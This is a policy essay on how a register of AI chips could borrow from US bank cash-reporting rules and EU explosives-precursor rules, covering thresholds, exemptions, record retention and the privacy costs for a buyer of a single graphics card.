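BIS's red flags already require chip sellers to use judgement, but a seller that turns down a suspicious order generally doesn't have to report it, as a bank would. In the Thai case, the buyer allegedly returned to the same seller within months, using a second company. If he had gone to a different seller, only a report on the first order would have connected the two orders.

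### Adding up transactions and the offence of splitting

Since 1987 banks have had to add up one person's cash transactions over a business day, including those at different branches and cash machines. They count deposits and withdrawals separately.

| Cash transactions | Automatic report? |
|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,000 deposited at two branches of one bank on the same day | yes, if the bank knows they are for the same person |
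| $6,000 deposited and $5,000 withdrawn on the same day | no |
| $9,000 deposited on each of three days | no |
| $6,000 deposited at each of two banks on the same day | no |

Splitting transactions to avoid a report, as with the three deposits of $9,000, is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money itself is legal. Banks have to file a suspicious-activity report when they think a customer is doing this. According to GAO, they filed more than 500,000 such reports in 2023 about transactions below the threshold. That was more than a tenth of all suspicious-activity reports.

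Some of these customers probably have nothing to hide. Bank employees told GAO that people sometimes cancel a large transaction or split it into smaller ones because they are uncomfortable giving personal details. They are trying to keep their names out of one report, but the bank then files another that names them and describes their suspicious behaviour.

A chip regime could also make it an offence to split orders to avoid a threshold. Prosecutors could then charge D, the company with hidden owners, for splitting its purchase into ten orders, even if no chips had yet reached China. A university that bought one server a year as grants arrived would not be guilty, because it did not intend to avoid the threshold. The offence would depend on the threshold being well known. Homeland Security investigators told GAO that raising the cash threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect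 knew what the threshold was.

The period for adding up purchases would have to be much longer than a day. Money launderers often have new cash to deposit every week, but a chip buyer can spread purchases over months and keep all the chips. A one-day total would miss D's orders unless D placed several on the same day, so a year is more sensible.

### Finding purchases from several sellers

A bank does not have to add up what a customer deposits at other banks. FinCEN has two programmes that partly fill this gap, and both could work for chip sellers.

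Under one arrangement, banks share information with each other voluntarily. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by the 2025 fiscal year, but only about 65,000 suspicious-activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned shared information. Chip sellers would have even less reason to take part, because their customer lists are valuable to competitors.

In the second, investigators send the names of suspects to FinCEN, which asks banks whether they have dealt with them. In the 2025 fiscal year, requests about 6,883 suspects produced 64,259 matches from among nearly 14,000 institutions, according to FinCEN. BIS could send a suspected smuggler's name to every large chip reseller in the same way. The resellers would keep the sales records themselves, so harmless buyers' names would stay out of a central database. But investigators would need a suspect first, so this cannot replace a register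 that adds up purchases by buyers they don't yet suspect.

Banks also record the names of both the person at the counter and the person who benefits from the transaction. Tax investigators told GAO that the name of the person at the counter is useful because a bank's other records may show only the business. A chip register could record both names, which would have helped in the Thai case.

Combining too many transactions in one report makes it hard to use. One bank told GAO it had seen reports naming more than 750 people or companies. In fiscal year 2023, investigators opened 52% of reports with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all reports. This was mainly because a long list of names matches more searches, and some officials said these reports produced false matches.

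Adding up by owner also requires knowing who the owners are. In 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to it, which freed more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report, according to the ABA Banking Journal. GAO later found that the Treasury had not identified ways to fill the gap. A chip register therefore could not rely on FinCEN to identify the owner of a Texas shell company like Hao Global, and would have to collect the information itself.

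### How banks exempt low-risk customers

Many businesses handle large amounts of cash every week, so Congress ordered the Treasury in 1994 to create exemptions from the automatic reports. Private individuals do not qualify, even if they are harmless.

| Customer | Exemption form required? | Yearly review? |
|---|---|---|
| Another bank or a government body | no | no |
| A company on a major stock exchange, or certain subsidiaries | yes | yes |
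| Another business that often handles large amounts of cash | yes | yes |
| A business that withdraws cash to pay its employees | yes | yes |

According to FinCEN, the last two kinds of customer must have made at least five reportable transactions in the previous year and been customers for at least two months. A bank can waive the two-month requirement if it documents why it believes the customer has a legitimate reason for using so much cash. The requirements used to be eight transactions and twelve months.

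A business does not qualify if more than half its revenue comes from certain activities, such as gambling, transferring money or selling cars. This can be hard to check, because a petrol station may also transfer money, and the bank has to find out how much of its revenue comes from transfers.

At the yearly review, the bank checks whether the customer still qualifies, for example by looking at its annual report. For the last two kinds of customer, the bank also has to review how it monitors the account for suspicious activity, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners. The exemption removes only the automatic reports, so if a restaurant's deposits suddenly triple, the bank may still have to report the change.

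Large banks told GAO that they rarely use these exemptions, because filing reports is quicker, cheaper and less risky. FinCEN estimates that a report takes about eight minutes. If an exemption takes two hours to set up, it saves time in its first year only when the customer makes more than 15 reportable transactions. The bank also risks a penalty if it exempts the wrong customer. Smaller banks said that few of their customers qualified. About 6,000 companies are listed on the two main American exchanges, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in the reports for the 2023 fiscal year.

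A chip seller would have even less reason to apply for exemptions, because most customers buy chips far less often than a restaurant deposits cash. If the university bought one server every three years, five purchases would take 15 years. An exemption that helps small chip buyers therefore has to take effect automatically, without a form from the seller.

The history requirements are also weak protection, since the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case could have met both. Continued monitoring is the more useful part of the bank procedure because it gives the seller a reason to review an exempt customer again when its orders change.

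### How much investigators use the reports

Investigators do not open most automatic reports. By the end of the 2023 fiscal year, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed since the start of fiscal year 2014. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. GAO combined portal use and use of these copies for 2023 alone, and found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year.

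These figures are only a rough measure of use. They miss cases where an investigator reads a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it, and they include reports that investigators downloaded in bulk and never read.

Suspicious-activity reports start far more investigations. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, opened 11.7% of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year because of a report to FinCEN. Of those cases, 89.3% began with a suspicious-activity report and 9.2% with an automatic cash report. Since banks file far fewer suspicious-activity reports, each one was about 43 times as likely to start a case:

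(89.3 ÷ 4.8) ÷ (9.2 ÷ 21.5) ≈ 43

This evidence covers only one agency, and some cases may have started from older reports. But in two-thirds of the agency's new cases, the main suspect also appeared in an automatic report, so these reports seem more useful for following up a case than for starting one. Chip registration would probably work similarly, since a register entry for one H100 is of little use until inspectors find that chip in Shanghai.

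In GAO's survey, 91% of law enforcement agencies considered the automatic reports important, but an estimated 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious-activity reports instead. The automatic reports may also help indirectly, because criminals who split their deposits to avoid them attract attention.

### Costs, over-reporting and closed accounts

GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that an automatic report costs a bank about $3.40. Some banks thought that was reasonable, but others estimated between $10 and $81, mainly because managers and compliance staff check each report. The 21.5 million reports filed in 2025 would cost banks $73 million at $3.40 each and $1.7 billion at $81 each. The $81 estimate comes from a small group of interviewed banks, so the true total is probably well below $1.7 billion.

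Banks have good reason to report too much. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three institutions in the 2025 fiscal year, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. One large bank told GAO that it collected personal details for cash transactions from $500 upwards, in case a customer's total for the day later passed the $10,000 threshold. Other large banks read the same rules differently and collected no such details below the threshold.

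Suspicious-activity reports rose from 4.3 million to 4.8 million between 2022 and 2025, but fraud may also have increased, so the rise alone does not show that banks are reporting defensively. Banks struggle to learn which reports are useful. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, complains that its members spend a lot of time writing these reports and get little feedback from law enforcement.

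Some banks avoid the risk by closing accounts. A 2018 survey by the Government Accountability Office found that most banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over the previous few years for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The border is a high-risk area, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. Some people also choose not to use banks. In a 2021 government survey, privacy was the third most common reason people without a bank account gave for not having one.

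Chip sellers could respond to penalties in the same way, by reporting every customer or refusing those who take too long to check, even though most flagged buyers may be harmless. Regulators could reduce this problem by punishing sellers for careless checks but not for every smuggler they miss. FinCEN proposed a similar rule for banks in April 2026. It would judge them on whether their programmes work and direct their effort towards riskier customers, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The agency acknowledges in the proposal that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

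### How fixed thresholds age

If the Treasury had adjusted the 1972 threshold of $10,000 for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Prices rose by about 4% a year on average over that period, which halves the real value of a fixed threshold roughly every 18 years. Banks must now report many cash transactions that would have been too small to report in 1972, although nobody decided to make the rule stricter.

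The number of automatic reports rose by 62% between 2002 and 2023, even though card payments reduced the use of cash. Inflation was probably one reason, but better software also helped banks find transactions they had to report. With an inflation-adjusted threshold, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

A cash reporting threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports in 2023. But investigators would have lost useful information, because they opened more reports of $20,000 or less than reports of larger amounts. About three-quarters of agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would harm their work. The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least $30,000.

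Chip thresholds age differently depending on what they measure.

| Threshold | What changes | Effect if nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash | prices rise | banks report more harmless customers |
| 4,800 TPP for one gaming card | cards get faster | the rule covers more gamers |
| 1,000 chips in one order | chips get faster | buyers get more computing power without stricter checks |
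| 12 million TPP at one data centre | chips get faster and training methods improve | fewer chips fit under the limit, but they can train more capable models |

Chip thresholds also become outdated much faster than the cash threshold. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, is about 2.3 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, from 2022. At that rate, the computing power in an order of 1,000 chips doubles about every two and a half years.

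A government can adjust a cash threshold with a single price index. For chips, faster gaming cards are a reason to raise the limit, while better training methods are a reason to lower it. A regulator could set separate limits, raising the one for a single card as gaming cards improve and lowering the one for a buyer's total computing power as training methods improve. That stops working if a single gaming card becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

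A large chip order is also more informative than a large cash deposit if the aim is to find out who could train a powerful model, because the amount of computing power is what the regime needs to measure. The size of a cash deposit is weak evidence of crime, since a supermarket's daily takings may be large and harmless. For catching smugglers, chips are more like cash, since a small order can be illegal and a large one legal.

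### Serial numbers and the number of sellers

Banknotes have serial numbers, but banks do not include them in cash reports. If police find $50,000 in a car, the reports cannot show which withdrawal it came from. A chip keeps its serial number through every sale, so an investigator can check it against the register. Jones adds in *OHGOOD* that a cryptographic key inside the chip would make the number harder to forge.

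A chip register can therefore leave out a small buyer's name, as Jones proposes, and still keep the chip traceable through the seller. This compromise is not possible for cash, because an unreported transaction leaves no central record.

Tracking chips has another advantage over reporting cash, because few companies manufacture chips, while about 335,000 businesses file reports with FinCEN. This advantage applies only at the factory. Shops that sell chips would be less prepared for reporting than banks, which already have compliance departments and know most of their customers.

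### Thresholds and exemptions that expire

The cash threshold has stayed the same for over 50 years, partly because it stays in force until somebody changes it. Congress ordered the Treasury to review it by January 2022, but the Treasury had not delivered its report by July 2024. A bill introduced in March 2025 would raise the threshold and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to Congress.wiki. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury might raise reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The standard threshold was still $10,000 that month.

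FinCEN also sets a temporary lower threshold in parts of Texas and New Mexico, where businesses that exchange or transfer money have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The current order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). Such orders last at most 180 days, so FinCEN has to decide each time whether to renew them. It has renewed the border orders since early 2025, so an expiry date does not guarantee that a temporary rule will end.

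BIS could use the same method to lower a chip threshold for a year in a region where smugglers have become active. Smugglers could move their orders elsewhere, but buyers in other regions would not face the extra checks. A general chip threshold could also expire every two years, so that BIS would have to compare it with the latest chips before renewing it.

Exemptions for companies could expire in the same way. A cloud company might have to confirm each year who owns it and how many chips it has, and would lose its exemption if it did not. Yearly confirmation would not work for private buyers whose names the register never recorded, so a lower limit for gaming cards could apply only to sales made after the change.

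## What tracking would cost the buyer of one graphics card

Suppose buyer A, the private person in the earlier examples, orders an RTX 5090 from an online shop, plays games on it for three years and then sells it to a student. Some plans would mostly leave A alone. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act excludes gaming products, and OHGOOD would stop tracking the card when A bought it, though it would keep the shop's order number. A stricter regime could register A by name.

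### One card under three designs

The table compares full registration, a sale record with only the shop's order number, and no record at all.

| | Full registration | Order number only | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the register holds | serial number, A's name and checked identity, date of each transfer | serial number, shop, order number, date | nothing |
| Who can link the card to A | anyone with access to the register | the shop, or someone who obtains its files | the shop, if it noted the serial number |
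| A sells the card to a student | both report the sale, and the student passes an identity check | nobody reports | nobody reports |
| A thief takes the card | A marks the entry as stolen | A asks the shop to have the serial number marked | A can tell only the police and an insurer |
| Police find the card in a large cluster | they get the last registered owner's name at once | they get the shop, which can name A | they ask the manufacturer, then distributors and shops |

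Even without a register, an online shop has A's name and address because it needs them to deliver the card, and tax law usually requires it to keep the invoice for several years. But the shop may not have recorded the serial number, so it could confirm that A bought an RTX 5090 but not which one. The order-number design would require the shop to scan each card it sold.

If A paid cash at the counter, the order number would lead only to a receipt without a name. Full registration would end anonymous purchases like this one, because the shop would have to check A's identity.

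Full registration also makes resale awkward. The student has to open an account to buy a used graphics card, and if A and the student both forget to report the sale, A remains the listed owner. With an order number, neither has to do anything, but the record still points to A years later. If the card then turns up in a cluster, A may have to explain having sold it to a stranger, so the student's messages would be worth keeping.

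A record of the sale helps the buyer only if the card is stolen. If the register marks the serial number as stolen, second-hand buyers can check it before they pay. The register doesn't need the original buyer's name for this, because the shop can confirm the purchase. A separate, voluntary list of stolen cards would allow the same check without recording every sale.

Suppose police find 3,000 gaming cards in a warehouse. Full registration could give them thousands of names, including many people who sold an old card and forgot to report it. With order numbers, police would first learn which shops sold the cards and when. If one shop sold 2,000 of them in a week, police could start there and might never need the name of someone who bought only one card.

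### Why an order number can be personal data

European privacy law may treat a list of serial numbers and order numbers as personal data even if it contains no names. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom the holder of the data, or someone else, could identify, even indirectly, by any method they are reasonably likely to use.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2016 to temporary internet addresses that the German government had stored from visits to its websites. The government did not know who was behind an address, but it appeared to have legal ways to find out through the visitor's internet provider, for instance after a cyberattack. The court held that the addresses could therefore be personal data for the government too. In 2023 it took the same approach to vehicle identification numbers, which are much like chip serial numbers.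 In 2025 it confirmed that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them.

A register whose staff could require shops to name a customer would therefore probably hold personal data about A, though a researcher who received the same list but could not question the shops might not be holding personal data. The GDPR wouldn't forbid the register, but the operator would need a legal basis for it, could use the entries only for stated purposes and would have to delete them when it no longer needed them. A could ask to see the entry by quoting the order number.

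### Who could read the register

Jones would make OHGOOD's register fully public by default. He argues that openness would help researchers, build public trust and leave fewer opportunities to hide dangerous uses of chips. He compares the register with the public lists of internet address ranges and nuclear reactors. Those lists mostly concern institutions, while a chip register could also include individuals.

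OHGOOD would release low-risk buyers, so A's name would not appear in the register. But someone who bought one used H100 for research at home might well stay in it because of the type of chip. Burglars could then learn from a public entry who owns a small object worth tens of thousands of dollars. Jones recognises that thieves could similarly target shipments by combining the register with public data on ships and aircraft. He suggests delaying publication or removing details about vulnerable points in the supply chain.

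Small companies would reveal their plans by registering their chips. If a start-up registered 64 chips in March and sold 32 in September, competitors might guess that it had planned to train a model but ran short of money. The GDPR doesn't protect data about companies, though it does protect data about a freelancer who trades under their own name.

Publishing the order numbers would also reveal how many orders some shops take, because many shops number them in sequence. If the register showed order 48,200 on 1 March and order 51,200 on 1 April, a competitor would know that the shop had taken about 3,000 orders that month. Anyone who had seen A's receipt could also look up the card. A random reference that only the shop could match to the order would hide the number of orders. If the shop left that reference off the receipt, people couldn't use the receipt to look up the card either.

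Courts in Europe might strike down a fully public register. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that let anyone look up companies' beneficial owners. It found that public access seriously interfered with privacy and went further than fighting money laundering required. A public list of chip owners would face the same objection.

Jones also lists three narrower options:

- Each government sees only the entries for chips in its own country.
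- The governments that have joined a treaty see all entries.
- Approved organisations outside government see selected data after explaining what they need it for, as researchers do with US census records.

He considers the first a minimum, because a government could order companies on its territory to hand over the information anyway. It would also expose A to the fewest readers, but it would slow down an investigation of cards bought in Germany and moved to Malaysia. Governments could handle such cases by asking each other about specific serial numbers, without opening their whole registers. The public could still see totals by country and by large company, which would be enough for most of the research Jones has in mind.

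### Location signals reveal more than ownership

A location check repeats, whereas an ownership record changes only when somebody sells the card. If A's card answered one location check a day, the operator would have 1,095 replies after three years, compared with two ownership entries, for the purchase and the resale. Even if the replies were accurate only to about 20 miles, they would show when A moved to another city or took the computer abroad. Missing replies would suggest when the computer was switched off. Each reply would also come from an internet address, which A's provider could link to a household.

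*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes linking the two kinds of data through a registry that stores the public key matching each chip's secret key. The operator can then check the chip's replies against the ownership record. Full registration would link every ping directly to A's name. If only an order number were recorded, one request to the shop would link the whole series of pings to a name.

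Police who find a card in a warehouse already know where it is and need to learn who owned it before. Location checks are useful earlier, for detecting that a chip has left the place where it should be. That is a reason to use them on data-centre chips sent abroad, but a weak reason to track the computer of someone who bought one graphics card. Regulators can record sales of gaming cards without checking where the cards are.

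### Safeguards for monitored chips

O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They discuss monitoring built into chips, which poses greater privacy risks than a sales register because it could report on training runs as well as location.

O'Gara and colleagues' first safeguard is to monitor only the highest-risk hardware. Gaming cards could be exempt because manufacturers do not design them for data centres or for training large models. O'Gara and colleagues also consider a stricter principle, under which governments would monitor chips only where the possible harm was too great for any later penalty to be enough, and could punish the developer afterwards for lesser harms. One card used for games falls well below this stricter standard.

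Where monitoring applies, the chip should disclose only specified data that help assess a model's capabilities. As few people as possible should receive the data, ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent. The chip could also enforce some rules itself, by blocking forbidden tasks without reporting anything.

A sales register could follow the same principle by storing the serial number, the shop and the order number, but not the price, the payment details or anything else in A's basket. This conflicts with one of Jones's warning signs, recent bulk purchases of memory or motherboards, because a shop could notice those only by checking what else its customers had bought.

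O'Gara and colleagues warn that these limits depend on what consumer hardware can do. If people could train dangerous models on consumer devices, more chips might need monitoring, and many of the paper's mechanisms would no longer be sufficient. They recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year. The worst outcome for A would be if consumer devices could train dangerous models, because the exemption would no longer be safe and replacing it would bring monitoring into millions of homes.

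### A law for shops that sell risky products

European shops already sell chemicals that most customers use harmlessly but that criminals could use to make explosives. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, sets different rules for these sales depending on the product and the buyer.

| Sale | What the shop checks | Customer record it must keep |
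|---|---|---|
| Anyone, product within the public limit | nothing, unless the sale looks suspicious | none for an ordinary sale |
| Private buyer with a licence, restricted product | identity and licence, at every sale | 18 months |
| Business, restricted product | the representative's identity, company details and intended use, usually once a year | 18 months |

Private buyers may not have a product above its concentration limit unless their country has chosen to license it, and licences also set a maximum concentration. When deciding whether to grant a licence, the authority considers the applicant's need, criminal record and storage plans, and whether a weaker product would do. A licence lasts at most three years.

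At each sale, the shop writes the amount on the buyer's licence. Without a central database, other shops can then see what the buyer has already bought. A chip regime could use the same method for private buyers who want more than a few cards, although a buyer could still hide purchases by using a second or forged licence.

Businesses do not need a licence, but the shop has to judge whether the intended use fits the customer's trade. It can skip this check if it has done one within the past year and the new purchase does not differ significantly from earlier ones. The studio could therefore buy another 200 cards without new paperwork, while an order for 2,000 would lead to a new check. D, the company with hidden owners, would also benefit, because its other nine orders of 60 chips would look normal after the first check, and the shop does not have to ask who ultimately owns the company.

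The law lists five signs of a suspicious sale. The customer:

- is unclear about what the product is for
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly
- wants an unusual quantity, combination or concentration
- will not prove their identity, address or professional status
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

These signs apply even to products within the public limit. A shop has to report a suspicious sale within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, with the customer's identity if possible. It also has to report suspicious attempted purchases, even if it turned the customer away. Sellers and professional users also have to report significant thefts or losses within 24 hours of discovering them.

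Online marketplaces have the same duty to detect and report suspicious sales. They do not have to monitor everything their users do, and they are not liable for a sale they missed if their procedures were reasonable. Under a similar rule for graphics cards, a marketplace might report an account that bought 50 used cards in a month, but it would have no reason to report A's sale to the student.

### Keeping records for 18 months

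Shops keep the records themselves and show them to inspectors or police on request. The European Union explains in the law's preamble that criminals may use a product long after they buy it, so investigators need records of past sales. It also acknowledges that handling the data interferes with the right to private life and places the records under the GDPR.

A time limit on keeping buyers' records reduces the damage from a leak. Suppose shops sell two million registered cards a year, each to a different person. They would hold 20 million people's details at any time if they kept the records for ten years, but only three million if they kept them for 18 months.

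But 18 months would be too short to trace A, who sold the card after three years. It might be long enough to investigate smugglers who buy new cards and ship them quickly. A regime could also use two periods, deleting the link between the serial number and A's order after 18 months but keeping the link to the shop for the card's useful life. Police could then still see that one shop had supplied 2,000 of the cards in a warehouse.

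The chemicals law should not be copied unchanged for chips, because it is strictest with private buyers. One person with a small amount of a chemical can be dangerous, so the law requires a professional need or a licence. Training a powerful model takes many chips, so a private person with one card is the least worrying buyer. A chip regime could borrow the shops' duties to check unusual orders and report suspicious ones, but it should not require someone buying one card for a hobby to justify the purchase.

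### Evidence on the law's results

The new law tightened the rules set by its 2013 predecessor. According to the preamble, the older law had helped to reduce the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from getting the chemicals. Countries had also chosen different systems of licences and registration, which made trade harder.

The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to evaluate the current law. Its consultation *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, now closed, covered the law's effectiveness, costs, benefits and effect on fundamental rights. Before the evaluation was due, the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025) had scheduled a 2026 proposal to revise the law.

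Each year, EU countries must send the Commission the numbers of suspicious sales, thefts, licence applications and inspections. A rise in reports could be due to more criminals or better-trained shop staff, as with suspicious-activity reports from banks. The figures also leave out customers who gave up a purchase because they did not want to show identification, so they are little help in estimating the burden on someone like A.

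Whenever the Commission changes a limit, the law requires a separate analysis showing that the change is unlikely to burden businesses or consumers disproportionately. A similar requirement would suit a limit on gaming cards, because a small change in the TPP limit can bring a whole model, and everyone who buys it, into the register.

### Whether a sealed record is safe enough

Some people would object even to an order number. They mainly argue that a government which builds a register for one purpose will find other uses for it. Many people buy a powerful card so that they can run AI models at home without a company reading their questions. A future government that wanted to ban certain models, or find out who uses them, could use the register to trace these people. It could trace even those who bought their cards before the rules changed, because their records would already exist.

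O'Gara and colleagues take this concern seriously, citing the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Critics objected that it threatened privacy and had technical weaknesses that could cause leaks, and few buyers adopted it. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar-sounding proposals to meet the same distrust. They also point out that a central monitoring body would attract attackers, even if its own staff never misused the data.

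Supporters of a limited record can reply that it adds little to what others already know. The shop has A's address, and the bank has a record of the payment. The register would add the serial number. Police would need a reason, and ideally a court order, to ask the shop for the name. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how much monitoring chips would add to existing digital surveillance, such as facial recognition and internet censorship.

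Aarne and Petrie make a similar case for registering data-centre chips, including fairly weak ones. They argue that the register would cost little to run and would make it much easier to extend oversight later if the chips proved more dangerous than expected. They do not apply this argument to gaming cards, which they would probably exempt. But it shows why the two sides disagree, because critics of a consumer register fear that same ability to extend oversight later.

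Deleting records after a set period answers the critics better than sealing them. A later government can change who may open a sealed record, but it cannot open one that the shop and the register have both deleted. It could still lengthen the period for records that have not yet expired, so a short period protects the buyer more than a long one. Deletion also loses information that might become important later. If a single gaming card became enough to train a dangerous model, governments would have no list of the people who already owned one.

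For A's card, an order number that expires seems a reasonable burden if smugglers are buying gaming cards in bulk from shops, because the record can expose the shop before anyone learns a customer's name. If smugglers mostly buy used cards from private owners, police tracing the order numbers would find thousands of people like A and learn little about where the cards went next.
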